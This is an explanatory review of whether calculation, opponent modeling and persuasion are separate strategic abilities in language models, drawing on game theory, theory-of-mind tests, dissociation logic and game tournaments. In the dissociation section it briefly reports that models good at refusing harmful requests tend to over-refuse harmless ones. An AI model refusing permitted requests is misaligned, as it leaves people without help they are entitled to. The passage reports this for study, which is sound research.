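# Calculation, opponent modeling and persuasion as separable components of strategic skill

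## What calculation, opponent modeling and persuasion are

Strategic skill is the ability to get good results when the outcome depends on other players' choices as well as one's own. A player can win by working out the consequences of moves (calculation), inferring what the other player thinks and intends (opponent modeling), or changing what the other player believes (persuasion). Researchers disagree about whether these are separate abilities or expressions of a single one in AI systems, especially large language models (programs trained on text to produce text). They also disagree about whether a model's score on tests of social understanding predicts how well it plays.

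Calculation here means working out the consequences of possible moves and replies, either by explicit reasoning or by look-ahead search, in which a program generates future positions and compares them. Opponent modeling means forming and updating a belief about what a particular other player knows, wants or will do. Persuasion means changing another player's beliefs, values or choices by communicating with them. Attacking a rook in chess also changes the opponent's choices, but it isn't persuasion because it works by changing the position.

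The rest of the vocabulary comes from game theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a game consists of two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff function for each. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. A belief here is a set of probabilities, where p(b) is the probability a player assigns to the opponent making move b. If u(a, b) is the player's payoff from action a when the opponent makes move b, then the expected payoff of a is the sum of p(b) × u(a, b) over every possible b. The best response is the action with the largest expected payoff.

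### An example: rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

In equilibrium play, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which each player picks each move at random with probability one third (Ganzfried, 2023, *Nonparametric Strategy Test*). In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, and the value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. A player who mixes the moves evenly averages 0 against a champion, but also only 0 against someone who plays rock every time.

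Now suppose the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it earns 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25 per round on average. The table shows the same calculation for every move, against this opponent and against one who plays rock even more often.

| The player's move | Opponent at 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | Opponent at 70% rock, 15% paper, 15% scissors |
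|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.25 | +0.55 |
| Scissors | −0.25 | −0.55 |
| One third each (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 |

Paper is the best response, and choosing it exploits the opponent, which means leaving equilibrium play to profit from the opponent's departure from it. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) describes competitive players doing this by studying each other's past matches, which reveal habits because humans cannot choose completely at random.

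A player can miss the +0.25 in two ways. One is to believe wrongly that scissors is the opponent's most likely move. Rock is then the correct choice given that belief, and it earns 0. The other is to believe rightly that rock is most likely but still choose scissors, which earns −0.25, half a point less than paper. Equilibrium play also earns 0, so an observer can't tell from the average score alone whether a player held the wrong belief or played the equilibrium.

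Persuasion becomes possible if the player may speak before the round. If she announces that she will play scissors, an opponent who half believes her shifts toward rock, say to 70%, with 15% each for paper and scissors. The payoff of paper then rises to +0.55. The message gains her 0.30 per round, but only if she follows it with paper. Equilibrium play would still earn 0, and she would lose 0.55 if she kept her word by playing scissors.

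The opponent in this story has to be somewhat gullible. Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, analyzed a zero-sum game in which one player can send a free message about what she intends to do. If both players are fully rational, and both know it, the message carries no information and the receiver ignores it. Crawford then added receivers who believe what they hear and receivers who assume the reverse. When there are enough of these receivers, lying benefits the sender, and her best message is the one that fools the larger group.

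### Where the belief comes from

The 50-25-25 opponent's numbers were given, but in practice a player has to estimate them. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of the field, Albrecht and Stone (2017) define a model of another agent as a function that takes in some of the history of play and predicts the agent's next action, its goals, or its general class of behavior.

Counting an opponent's past moves is the simplest way to model that opponent. In Ganzfried's illustration, an opponent has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. The counts suggest probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15, so the best response is scissors. But counting ignores the order of moves. An opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each a third of the time and looks unexploitable by this method, though a player who noticed the cycle would win every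 round. Ganzfried ran a statistical test on 500 people who had each played 50 rounds against a computer. For 195 of them, the test rejected the hypothesis of independent, evenly weighted choices, and in 168 of those cases the evidence against it came only from the order of the moves.

Exploiting an opponent also leaves a player open to exploitation. A player who always chooses paper loses every round once the opponent switches to scissors, and a cunning opponent might play rock for a while to lure the player into choosing paper. One remedy Ganzfried describes is to start with equilibrium play and depart from it only if the opponent's observed play clearly differs from equilibrium.

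Another is to exploit the opponent only partially. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) describes the restricted Nash response, in which the player prepares for an opponent who follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to do anything. At p = 1 the result is the plain best response, and lower values give more protection. In the running example, setting p to 0.8 leads the player to choose paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. This mix earns about +0.17 per round if the model is right and loses at most 0.33 per round on average if it is wrong. Pure paper earns +0.25 if the model is right but can lose 1 per round if it is wrong. How far to trust a belief is therefore a separate question from whether it is accurate.

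### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

This counting requires no thought about the opponent's mind. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use these to predict or influence them. A player with theory of mind might reason that the opponent chooses rock because she expects scissors, and so predict that she will switch once she stops expecting scissors.

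The classic test of this ability is the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used with children in 1985. The experimenter shows the child two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. The child passes by answering "the basket". Sally didn't see Anne move the marble, so she should still believe it is there. Psychologists call this a false-belief test. Sally's belief has to be false because otherwise a child could answer correctly by reporting where the marble really is.

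Passing the test is limited evidence that a child attributes beliefs to others. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a child can answer correctly by using the rule "people look for things where they last saw them", without attributing any belief to Sally. They also object that the child only predicts Sally's behavior and never has to interact with her. In terms of the example above, the test covers only p(b). The child doesn't act on the prediction, so there is no payoff and no best response to find.

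The same separation is possible inside a game. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) had language models watch rock-paper-scissors and forecast the probabilities of the strategies in play, then compared the forecasts with the true distribution from the game engine. This tests opponent modeling without requiring the models to play. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) calls predicting another agent "literal theory of mind" and adapting one's own behavior to that agent "functional theory of mind."

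### How games differ in what they reward

Rock-paper-scissors doesn't require deep look-ahead. A round ends after one simultaneous choice, and the only calculation is a sum of three terms. In chess, both players see the whole board, and much of the difficulty lies in following long chains of moves and replies. In poker, the cards are hidden, so a player has to combine calculation with beliefs about what the opponent holds and what a bet reveals. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances in which players negotiate privately and then submit their orders at the same time, a player who cannot persuade anyone will do badly however well she calculates. Google DeepMind had this sort of contrast in mind when it added poker and the social deduction game Werewolf to its public testing platform. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that people rarely make real decisions with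 the perfect information that chess players have.

Researchers can measure some of these differences. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates new two-player betting games with cards, and scores each game by simulation. A game has high "temporal contingency" if the comparison between actions now depends heavily on what happens later in the deal. It has high "opponent dependence" if the relative payoffs of actions change depending on who the opponent is. Across 50 games, no two of the paper's five measures had a correlation stronger than 0.50, so a game can make heavy demands of one sort and light demands of another. These correlations are between properties of games, so they don't show whether players who meet one demand well also meet the others well.

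Riemer and colleagues suggest measuring how much a player loses by preparing perfectly for the wrong opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, imagine one opponent who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors. A player who has prepared for the rock player chooses paper, which loses nothing against that opponent. Against the paper player it ties where scissors would have won, a loss of 1, and against the scissors player it loses where rock would have won, a loss of 2. The average loss across the three opponents is 1.0 per round, which is large because the most a player can win is 1. Rock-paper-scissors is therefore close to a pure test of reading the opponent, which makes it convenient for experiments but a poor guide to chess.

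### Where the boundaries are hard to draw

Calculation requires some assumption about how the opponent will reply. The traditional assumption in chess programs, as Albrecht and Stone recount, is minimax, which chooses the move whose worst outcome is best, as if the opponent never errs. Suppose a player can choose between a quiet move that draws (0) whatever the reply and a trap that wins (+1) unless the opponent finds the one good answer, in which case it loses (−1). Minimax selects the quiet move. A player who believes that this opponent will miss the answer three times in four expects 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 from the trap, and sets it. Both choices use calculation, but the second also uses a belief about a particular opponent. Minimax arguably contains a degenerate opponent model, the same for everybody. Under the definitions used here it doesn't count as opponent modeling, because it involves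 no belief about a particular player and nothing to update.

Bluffing is harder to classify because it can be analyzed mathematically even though it looks like psychology, an attempt to plant a false belief. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, observed that people supposed bluffing put poker beyond mathematics. In the simple poker model of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, the first player at equilibrium bets with high and low hands and checks with middling ones. Norman, in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, notes that the bets with low hands are usually interpreted as bluffs.

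*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) describes a game in which each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. A higher claim scores better, but the opponent may challenge it, gaining 4 for catching a bluff and losing 2 for a false accusation. At the equilibrium computed in the paper, players with a 1 or a 2 always overstate, everyone else is honest, and any claim of 3 or more is a bluff one time in three. At that rate, a challenge gains nothing on average, because the expected gain of 4 × 1/3 equals the expected loss of 2 × 2/3. A player could arrive at this policy by arithmetic alone, without considering the particular opponent. Another could make the same claim because she has noticed that this opponent is timid. The bluff is both a calculated action and an attempt to influence a belief,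 and seeing it is not enough to tell which ability produced it.

Persuasion also may or may not involve modeling the other person. In an example from Moore and colleagues, someone who wants a friend to adopt a vegan diet might find out whether the friend cares about animals, the environment or time spent cooking, and choose an argument accordingly. This is planning theory of mind, which means planning actions or messages to produce a chosen belief or decision in someone else. But the persuader might instead recite arguments that work on most people, or overwhelm the friend with statistics, and succeed without knowing anything about what this friend thinks. Crawford's liar is an intermediate case, because she needs to know which kind of receiver is more common but nothing about her particular receiver.

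These overlaps allow three views of strategic skill. The first is that it is a single general ability, so a model that reasons better will also calculate, read opponents and persuade better. The second is that it consists of separate parts, any of which can be strong while the others are weak. On this view, engineers can also build the parts separately, as Meta's researchers did when they joined a planning component to a dialogue component in Cicero, their Diplomacy program. The third is that the parts mean little in isolation, and the only informative test is whether a player's choices suit the opponent it faces.

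## How to tell whether two abilities are separate

Researchers have four ways to test whether strategic skill is one general ability or a set of separate parts. They can correlate scores across many models, look for models with opposite strengths, alter one ability and measure the others, or examine a model's internal activity while it works. All four methods can mislead, and so can the game scores they often rely on.

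### Correlation across models

The simplest approach is to give many models two tests and see whether those that do well on one also do well on the other. With more tests, researchers use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations between scores. On ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), one factor usually dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites earlier studies in which correlations between tests averaged 0.56 and 0.73.

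Factor analysis can find separate abilities when the tests differ enough. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77%.

Even a strong correlation between test scores is weak evidence that a single mechanism produces them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical fact that scores correlate from the theory that one capacity causes them all. Scores might also correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of many small skills. For example, tests of opponent modeling and persuasion both require a model to understand English, follow instructions and keep track of who said what.

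A weak correlation is also hard to interpret, because noise in the tests lowers it. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models rather than chance. A researcher should expect to see the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Suppose opponent modeling and persuasion really correlate at 0.9, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. The researcher will see about 0.9 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58, and may conclude that the abilities are only loosely related. Even if they were the same ability, the figure would be only 0.65. Games involving luck are especially noisy. Shadarevian and colleagues found that noise accounted for about half of the apparent tendency of models to do better at some of their generated card games than at others.

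Small samples add to the uncertainty. If 12 models give a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.10 to 0.83, which is compatible with no relationship or a very strong one. With 100 models, the interval would be about 0.34 to 0.63. Both calculations assume that the models are independent, which is doubtful when several come from the same company or are versions of the same system.

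Progress between model generations has the opposite effect to noise and makes abilities look more closely related than they are. Suppose three generations of models average 30, 50 and 70 on both of two tests. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 and are uncorrelated with scores on the other. Pooling the three generations produces a correlation of about 0.73.

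Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, estimated how much this matters for real benchmarks, using scores on 12 benchmarks from 96 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting). Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval for the fall ran from −5 to +33 percentage points, which includes zero. Krakauer made a similar adjustment with 19 models and five benchmarks, and the share of the largest component fell from 90% to 77%. Progress between model generations probably explains some of the correlation between benchmarks, but a large common factor remained after the adjustment in both studies.

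If newer models are better at everything because one underlying ability has improved, removing the trend across release dates also removes the evidence for that ability. Comparing models released at about the same time avoids this problem but leaves fewer models to compare.

Zhu also found that two reasonable methods can give opposite answers. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work, and they did not form a separate factor. Yet three factors predicted a model's score on one of these benchmarks better than a single average of its other scores did, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. With fewer than a hundred cases, a small second ability may improve predictions even if it is too weak to show up as a factor. So a study that finds only one factor in strategic skill would not rule out a second ability.

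### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced the same question about human memory. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a patient, HM, who could still repeat six digits after brain surgery but could not form lasting memories of new events. This is a dissociation, a case in which one ability is strong or improves while another is weak or does not improve. It did not prove that short-term and long-term memory were separate systems. Under the dominant theory of the 1960s, memories passed through short-term memory to reach long-term storage, so HM might only have lost something needed for the last step.

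Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described KF, who after a head injury could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Shallice had called this combination "theoretically impossible" when he first heard of it. HM and KF form a double dissociation, in which a second case shows the reverse of the first. Their cases shifted opinion towards theories with a separate route into long-term memory.

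HM's case alone could not show that two abilities are separate, because a single dissociation may show only that one task is harder than the other. Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which does not show that the brain has a separate system for each. Similarly, a language model that passes the Sally-Anne test but loses at Diplomacy may have one modest ability that is enough for the test but not for the game.

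A reverse case helps only if researchers compare the right numbers. The invented scores below show how five models did on a quiz about what an opponent will do and then in a negotiation game.

| Model | Prediction quiz (out of 100) | Negotiation game (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 |
| B | 10 | 30 |
| C | 90 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 75 |
| E | 50 | 30 |

A is better at the quiz than the game, B is better at the game than the quiz, and A beats B at both. A single ability could explain this apparent double dissociation if A has more of it and the quiz score drops faster than the game score as the ability declines. C and D are more informative because C beats D at the quiz and D beats C at the game. A single ability that helps with both tasks cannot produce this crossover, which is why Davies, following Shallice, treats it as the crucial pattern. The differences must also be larger than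 chance would produce, a condition that *Wanted* (Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, 2003) includes in its definition of a dissociation.

A crossover can still come from a single process if that process helps with one task and hurts with the other. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that models that score well on two benchmarks of refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on a benchmark that penalizes refusing harmless ones. The two kinds of benchmark lie at opposite ends of one factor, so a cautious model and a permissive model would cross over because of a single difference, their tendency to refuse. A reluctance to lie might work the same way, helping a model in a game of trust and hurting it in a game of deception.

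Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce both kinds of dissociation, and proposed a stricter criterion called reversed association. It requires one comparison in which the two scores move together and another in which they move in opposite directions. The table contains both, since D beats E at both tasks, while C beats D at one task and loses to D at the other. A single process could not produce both patterns if more of it always moved a given score in the same direction, because the two scores would then either always move together or always move in opposite directions.

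*Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij, 2003) showed that a reversed association implies at least two processes, but not that the processes are independent. In its counterexample, one process weakens as the other grows stronger, and performance on a task that uses both improves and then declines. A reversed association also doesn't show that each task has its own process, because both tasks may use both processes.

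Two abilities may also share almost all their mechanisms and still dissociate. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, compares a person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts with a person who has the reverse allergy. These cases don't show that people digest prawns and peanuts with separate systems. Likewise, two language models might differ only in whether they learned the format of a particular negotiation.

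Chance can also produce what looks like a double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett built a neural network with a single mechanism and found apparent double dissociations in it, which they attributed to the extremes of ordinary random variation. A researcher with results for dozens of models and games can almost always find two models that each outperform the other on some game. To guard against this, the researcher can choose the pair using one set of games and test it again on new ones.

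Davies accepts that a double dissociation doesn't logically entail separate mechanisms. He replies that evidence never logically entails a scientific theory, and that a double dissociation still supports whichever theory explains it best. That seems right, so a crossover between two language models is useful evidence but needs support from other kinds of evidence.

### Changing a model and looking inside it

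A researcher can deliberately damage one part of a language model, compare the model with the undamaged original, and then repeat this with another part. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) applies this method to language. Damaging a model's attention components, which combine information from different words, caused different symptoms from damaging its feed-forward components, which process each position in the text separately.

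If damage to opponent modeling left persuasion intact, that would be good evidence that the model can persuade without the damaged part, but it is hard to damage only the intended ability. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched several openly available models for the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that most affected theory-of-mind answers, excluding those important for language in general. Altering these parameters, as little as 0.001% of a model's total, substantially lowered its theory-of-mind scores but barely changed its ability to predict ordinary text. Altering random parameters did not substantially lower the theory-of-mind scores.

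When Wu and colleagues ran more tests, they found that most of the altered models had also become worse at copying out a passage and answering general knowledge questions, so the effect was less selective than it first looked. The altered parameters are involved in tracking the positions of words. A model that loses track of word order will fail a false-belief story whether or not it has a separate ability to reason about beliefs.

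Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used stronger controls to test whether theory of mind and pragmatics, the understanding of implied meaning, share internal mechanisms. Scores on the two correlated at 0.68 across 48 models. In 20 of the models, the researchers then looked for units that responded differently to stories about people's beliefs than to similar stories without them. One comparison story describes an outdated printed bus schedule, which is wrong without anyone's belief being at issue. The researchers switched off the units they found, at most 1% of a model's total, and in a control condition switched off the same number of units that had responded least.

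On average, switching off the belief-related units lowered both theory-of-mind and pragmatics scores by more than the control did. Scores on basic language tests did not clearly fall. This is better evidence than the correlation alone that theory of mind and pragmatics share machinery, but the harm to pragmatics was not clearly greater than the harm to basic language. In the models where this was checked, tracking objects in a story also suffered about as much as theory of mind did, so the shared units may be for keeping track of information in general rather than for reasoning about minds.

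The experiment also shows why looking inside a model is not enough to establish that two abilities are separate. Stories about whether a speaker was being literal, ironic or deceitful activated a distinct set of units, concentrated in the models' last layers. But switching these units off did not clearly do more harm than the control, and units can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Similarly, probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a belief from a model's internal activity, can detect information that the model never uses. Two tasks that activate different units may also still share most of their machinery, as Chater pointed out about brain scans.

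### What else a game score measures

All these methods assume that a score on a strategic task mostly reflects strategy. But a language model playing a game also has to follow the rules, remember what has happened and write its move in a format the program accepts. Suppose one model wins 70% of the games it completes but forfeits 40% of all its games by making invalid moves. It wins 42% overall and ranks below a model that never forfeits and wins 50%. If two tests both penalize bad formatting, their scores will correlate for that reason alone. If only one of them does, the result may look like a dissociation.

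The MINDGAMES arena, a competition held as part of the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, shows how large this effect can be. (It is unrelated to the MindGames persuasion task of Moore and colleagues.) *MINDGAMES* (2026), written by the organizers and participating teams, covers 944 agents from 76 teams and 29,571 games. The agents played four games:

- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it.
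- In the three-player iterated prisoner's dilemma, players talk and then privately choose whether to cooperate with or betray each of the others, over several rounds.
- In Codenames, one player gives one-word clues so that a teammate can pick the right words from a board.
- In Secret Mafia, a hidden minority of players tries to eliminate the others, who discuss and vote on whom to expel.

The table shows how often something went wrong in the final stage, which used frozen versions of the agents.

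| Game | Games with at least one error | What happened after an invalid move |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | The program substituted "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% | One retry, then forfeit |
| Codenames | 38.6% | The game ended at once |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | One retry, then forfeit; the program silently corrected some errors |

Secret Mafia had the most distorted ranking. The top agent in the small-model division made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but an opponent made one in 129 of them, and 61 games ended because an opponent forfeited. The next two agents had similar records. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual eight to twelve, so players had little time to deceive each other or detect deception. The organizers call this an "error-survival confound" because agents rose in the ranking partly by staying in the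 game while others broke the rules. Some of the errors were failures of memory, such as trying to protect a player who was already out.

Codenames results partly reflected whether agents gave legal clues. For the three leading small-model agents, 35% to 52% of games ended because an opponent gave an illegal clue, and 6% to 25% ended because the agent itself did. Colonel Blotto results are easier to interpret because the top three agents caused no forfeits in 446 games. The organizers also consider the prisoner's dilemma ranking relatively easy to interpret, but the absence of forfeits there is partly due to the rules, under which gibberish would have counted as cooperation. A formatting failure could therefore look like a trusting strategy.

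A drop in errors can also be mistaken for a gain in strategic skill. Between the competition's first stage and its final, the share of Codenames games with an error fell from 85.4% to 38.6%. An agent whose results improved over that period might have become better at choosing clues, or only at avoiding illegal ones.

The competition also produced an apparent dissociation. One team raised its agent's win rate as an ordinary villager in Secret Mafia from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as a member of the mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. The difficulty objection applies here too, so this is weak evidence that detecting deception and practicing it are separate abilities. The mafia role was easier for agents in general, and an agent that already wins about nine games in ten has little room to improve.

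Better design can remove much of the problem. The organizers recommend reporting error-free games separately, along with how often each agent and its opponents forfeit. Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model a menu of legal moves and had to replace at most 0.33% of moves.

### What a convincing test would need

To show that two strategic abilities are separate in language models, a study would need:

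- at least two tests of each ability in different formats, with published reliabilities and with scores well away from the floor and the ceiling;
- several dozen distinct models, including enough from the same period to separate the abilities from general progress;
- results for games without invalid moves, reported separately;
- a crossover between models that recurs on new games, and preferably a reversed association;
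- an intervention on each ability in turn that leaves the other largely unchanged, with a control intervention of the same size and checks on reading, memory and rule-following.

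## The view that strategic skill is one general ability

If strategic skill is a single ability, the same models should perform best at chess, poker and negotiation. The argument for this view is that calculation, opponent modeling and persuasion all require the same kind of reasoning. In calculation, a player works out what follows from a move; in opponent modeling, what plan would explain the opponent's moves so far; and in persuasion, what the listener will conclude from a message. A model that gets better at working out consequences and catching its own mistakes should therefore improve at all three.

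Public rankings offer some support for this view. Kelly reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on Google DeepMind's Game Arena in both chess and Werewolf, although chess requires no conversation and Werewolf consists mostly of talking and voting. However, the same company built both models, and we can't tell from the top two places whether the rankings are similar further down.

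The pattern is similar outside games. In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. Benchmarks from different categories agree almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

Good scores on ordinary benchmarks don't guarantee good play, though. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) describes a test of eight games, including checkers, Stratego and a game of deception. Its ranking of models correlated at no more than 0.66 with any of nine existing benchmarks. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because each model played only 20 matches of each game. A model that wins half of them would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points on its win rate.

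### The GENSTRAT tournament

Shadarevian and colleagues ran a far larger test in 2026 with GENSTRAT, their generator of two-player betting games. Because the games were new, no model could have learned them in training. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 games. Nine of the models played in April and May, and the other three played in September. Each match was a single deal. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so neither gained from better cards.

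In one of the harder games, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight and puts 3 of her 10 chips in the pot. Certain hands secretly let a player peek at one of the opponent's cards. Up to two rounds of betting follow, with a chance to peek and draw again between them, and the players may then swap cards. The higher total wins, but every king subtracts 3 points and a pair of jacks adds 3.

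The generator tried 12,351 designs and kept 2,000 that passed automatic checks, such as whether the two seats were reasonably balanced. The researchers picked 50 that differed as much as possible and measured each on five axes, using simulated play without language models.

| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations players reach in 3,000 deals of random play |
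| Temporal contingency | How far the comparison between actions depends on unseen cards and later play |
| Opponent dependence | How far the comparison between actions changes from one opponent to another |
| Private information | How much a search program loses if it ignores its own cards |
| Precision | How much the best action gains over the nearest alternatives |

Temporal contingency is not a reliable measure of calculation, because a game can score high on it without requiring any planning. In an example from the paper, a player bets on a hidden coin flip. The game gets the highest possible score because the better bet depends entirely on the coin, but the player has nothing to work out.

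A model's strength is how many chips per game it beats the average model by, adjusted for the opponents it met. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first at +0.72 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B last at −2.56, with the other ten between −0.55 and +0.64. This single number described the results well. In 41 of the 47 pairs of models that met, the higher-ranked model came out ahead, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. The ranking also depended little on the choice of games. Rankings based on five randomly chosen games had a median correlation of 0.89 with the full ranking.

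### Transfer to other kinds of game

The researchers tested whether the ranking would hold in games that no model had played. They drew ten more betting games from the generator and predicted each model's strength before any match. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.96. In ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. Ten of the models also played six games that the researchers built outside the betting-game generator. In two of these, the market and the negotiation, both players can gain at once.

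| Game | What the players do | Rank correlation with the original ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Pursue secret objectives, steal and peek at cards, then make accusations | 0.88 |
| Declare Race | Bluff, and choose when to end the game with a declaration the opponent may challenge | 0.84 |
| Bargaining | Negotiate a contract on four issues | 0.82 |
| Board game | Move pieces on a hexagonal board that they see only in part | 0.79 |
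| Market | Compete repeatedly to sell products, with lasting investments in capacity | 0.78 |
| Market Salad | Draft cards from a market in which one rank is poisonous | 0.66 |
| All six, pooled | | 0.95 |

The correlations for single games show little more than that strong models beat weak ones. Five of the ten models were much stronger than the other five, so a ranking that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would still correlate with the original ranking at 0.76 on average. The pooled correlation shows more, because the pooled ranking also agrees with the original within each group, at 0.7 for the stronger five and 0.9 for the weaker five, although correlations based on five models are very uncertain.

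The ranking may carry over only because some models are better at everything. To test this, the researchers used scores from LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers. These scores correlated with strength in the six new games at 0.72. With LMArena scores held fixed, strength in the betting games still correlated with strength in the new games at 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.00). Claude Fable 5.1, for example, led LMArena but came sixth in the betting games, and it also did worse in the new games than its LMArena rank suggests.

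This supports a general ability to play games, but it is some evidence against the idea that this ability is just general reasoning, because controlling for reasoning should then have removed the link. But users' votes are an imperfect measure of reasoning, since users also favor pleasant, well-presented answers. Controlling for votes therefore leaves some of the difference in reasoning in place, so the result can't settle whether a distinct strategic ability exists.

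Shadarevian and colleagues tested the role of reasoning more directly by having four models play identical deals at low and high reasoning effort. Each model won more chips at high effort, by 0.06 to 0.53 per game. Only the largest gain was statistically significant, and it came from just three games, so the evidence that more reasoning produces better play is only suggestive.

### How much depends on the game

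The same tournament contains evidence against a single ability. If models differed in only one respect, one might expect a model's advantage to be the same in every game. Shadarevian and colleagues separated differences in models' average strength from the interaction, which is how much better or worse a model does in a particular game than its average would suggest. After they corrected for noise, the variance of the interaction was 0.34 times the variance in average strength (interval 0.20 to 0.54).

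This ratio depends heavily on Llama 3.3 70B, by far the weakest model. Leaving it out reduces the variance in average strength by three quarters and the interaction by half, so the ratio rises to 0.65. The choice of game therefore matters a good deal among the other eleven models, but the interval, 0.14 to 1.31, is too wide to tell whether the interaction is small or larger than the variance in average strength.

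An interaction can also arise without a second ability. Suppose one model beats another by 2 chips in an easy game and 6 chips in a hard one. Greater skill at the same thing could explain both results, yet the ratio would be 0.25 because the margins differ from their average of 4. In the tournament, the gap between the best and worst models also grew, from 1.83 chips in the third of games with the least temporal contingency to 3.00 in the middle third and 4.96 in the highest. If all differences between models grew in that proportion, the ratio would be about 0.16, nearly half of the 0.34 observed.

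In the six new games, Claude Fable 5.1 did better than GPT-5.4 in the board game and the market, while GPT-5.4 did better in the negotiation and all three card games. A single ability could make the gap between two models larger in some games, but it should not change which model is ahead. However, each game had at most 36 pairs of matches spread over ten models, so the reversal is weak evidence until it is confirmed on new games.

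Shadarevian and colleagues also found a factor that accounts for 38% of the variance in their results. This figure measures something different from the 90% that Krakauer found for ordinary benchmarks, because the two analyses standardized scores differently. Krakauer standardized each benchmark across models, which preserves the tendency of some models to score higher on everything. Shadarevian and colleagues standardized each model across games, which removes that tendency. For example, if one model beat another by exactly 2 chips in every game, subtracting each model's own average would leave no difference between them, even though the first model was better at every game.

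The 38% instead reflects a shared pattern in where models do better or worse than their own average. This pattern correlates at 0.73 with temporal contingency, because strong models gain most in games with high temporal contingency and weak models lose most. A single ability that matters more in harder games would produce this pattern. The next factor accounted for 16%, no more than chance could produce, although 50 games may be too few to detect weaker patterns.

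A general factor of the usual kind may be weakening in newer models. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. But the later group contained only four models.

### Whether the tournament tested opponent modeling

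A ranking that holds across many games provides little evidence about opponent modeling if none of the games rewards it. The tournament gave models almost no chance to learn about an opponent, because they made only two or three moves per match on average and kept no memory between matches.

Knowing the opponent would have helped little in these games. The researchers simulated how much a player would gain at a single decision from knowing which opponent it faced, compared with preparing for the whole range of opponents. In every game the gain was within 0.05 standard deviations of zero. A game can score high on opponent dependence and still offer little gain, because the best action may be the same against different opponents even if the size of its advantage varies.

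A model could do well by playing the equilibrium strategy, which requires no beliefs about a particular opponent. The researchers solved 27 of the games, and the five strongest models they tested broke even against the equilibrium strategy, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. Much of the ranking may therefore reflect calculation alone.

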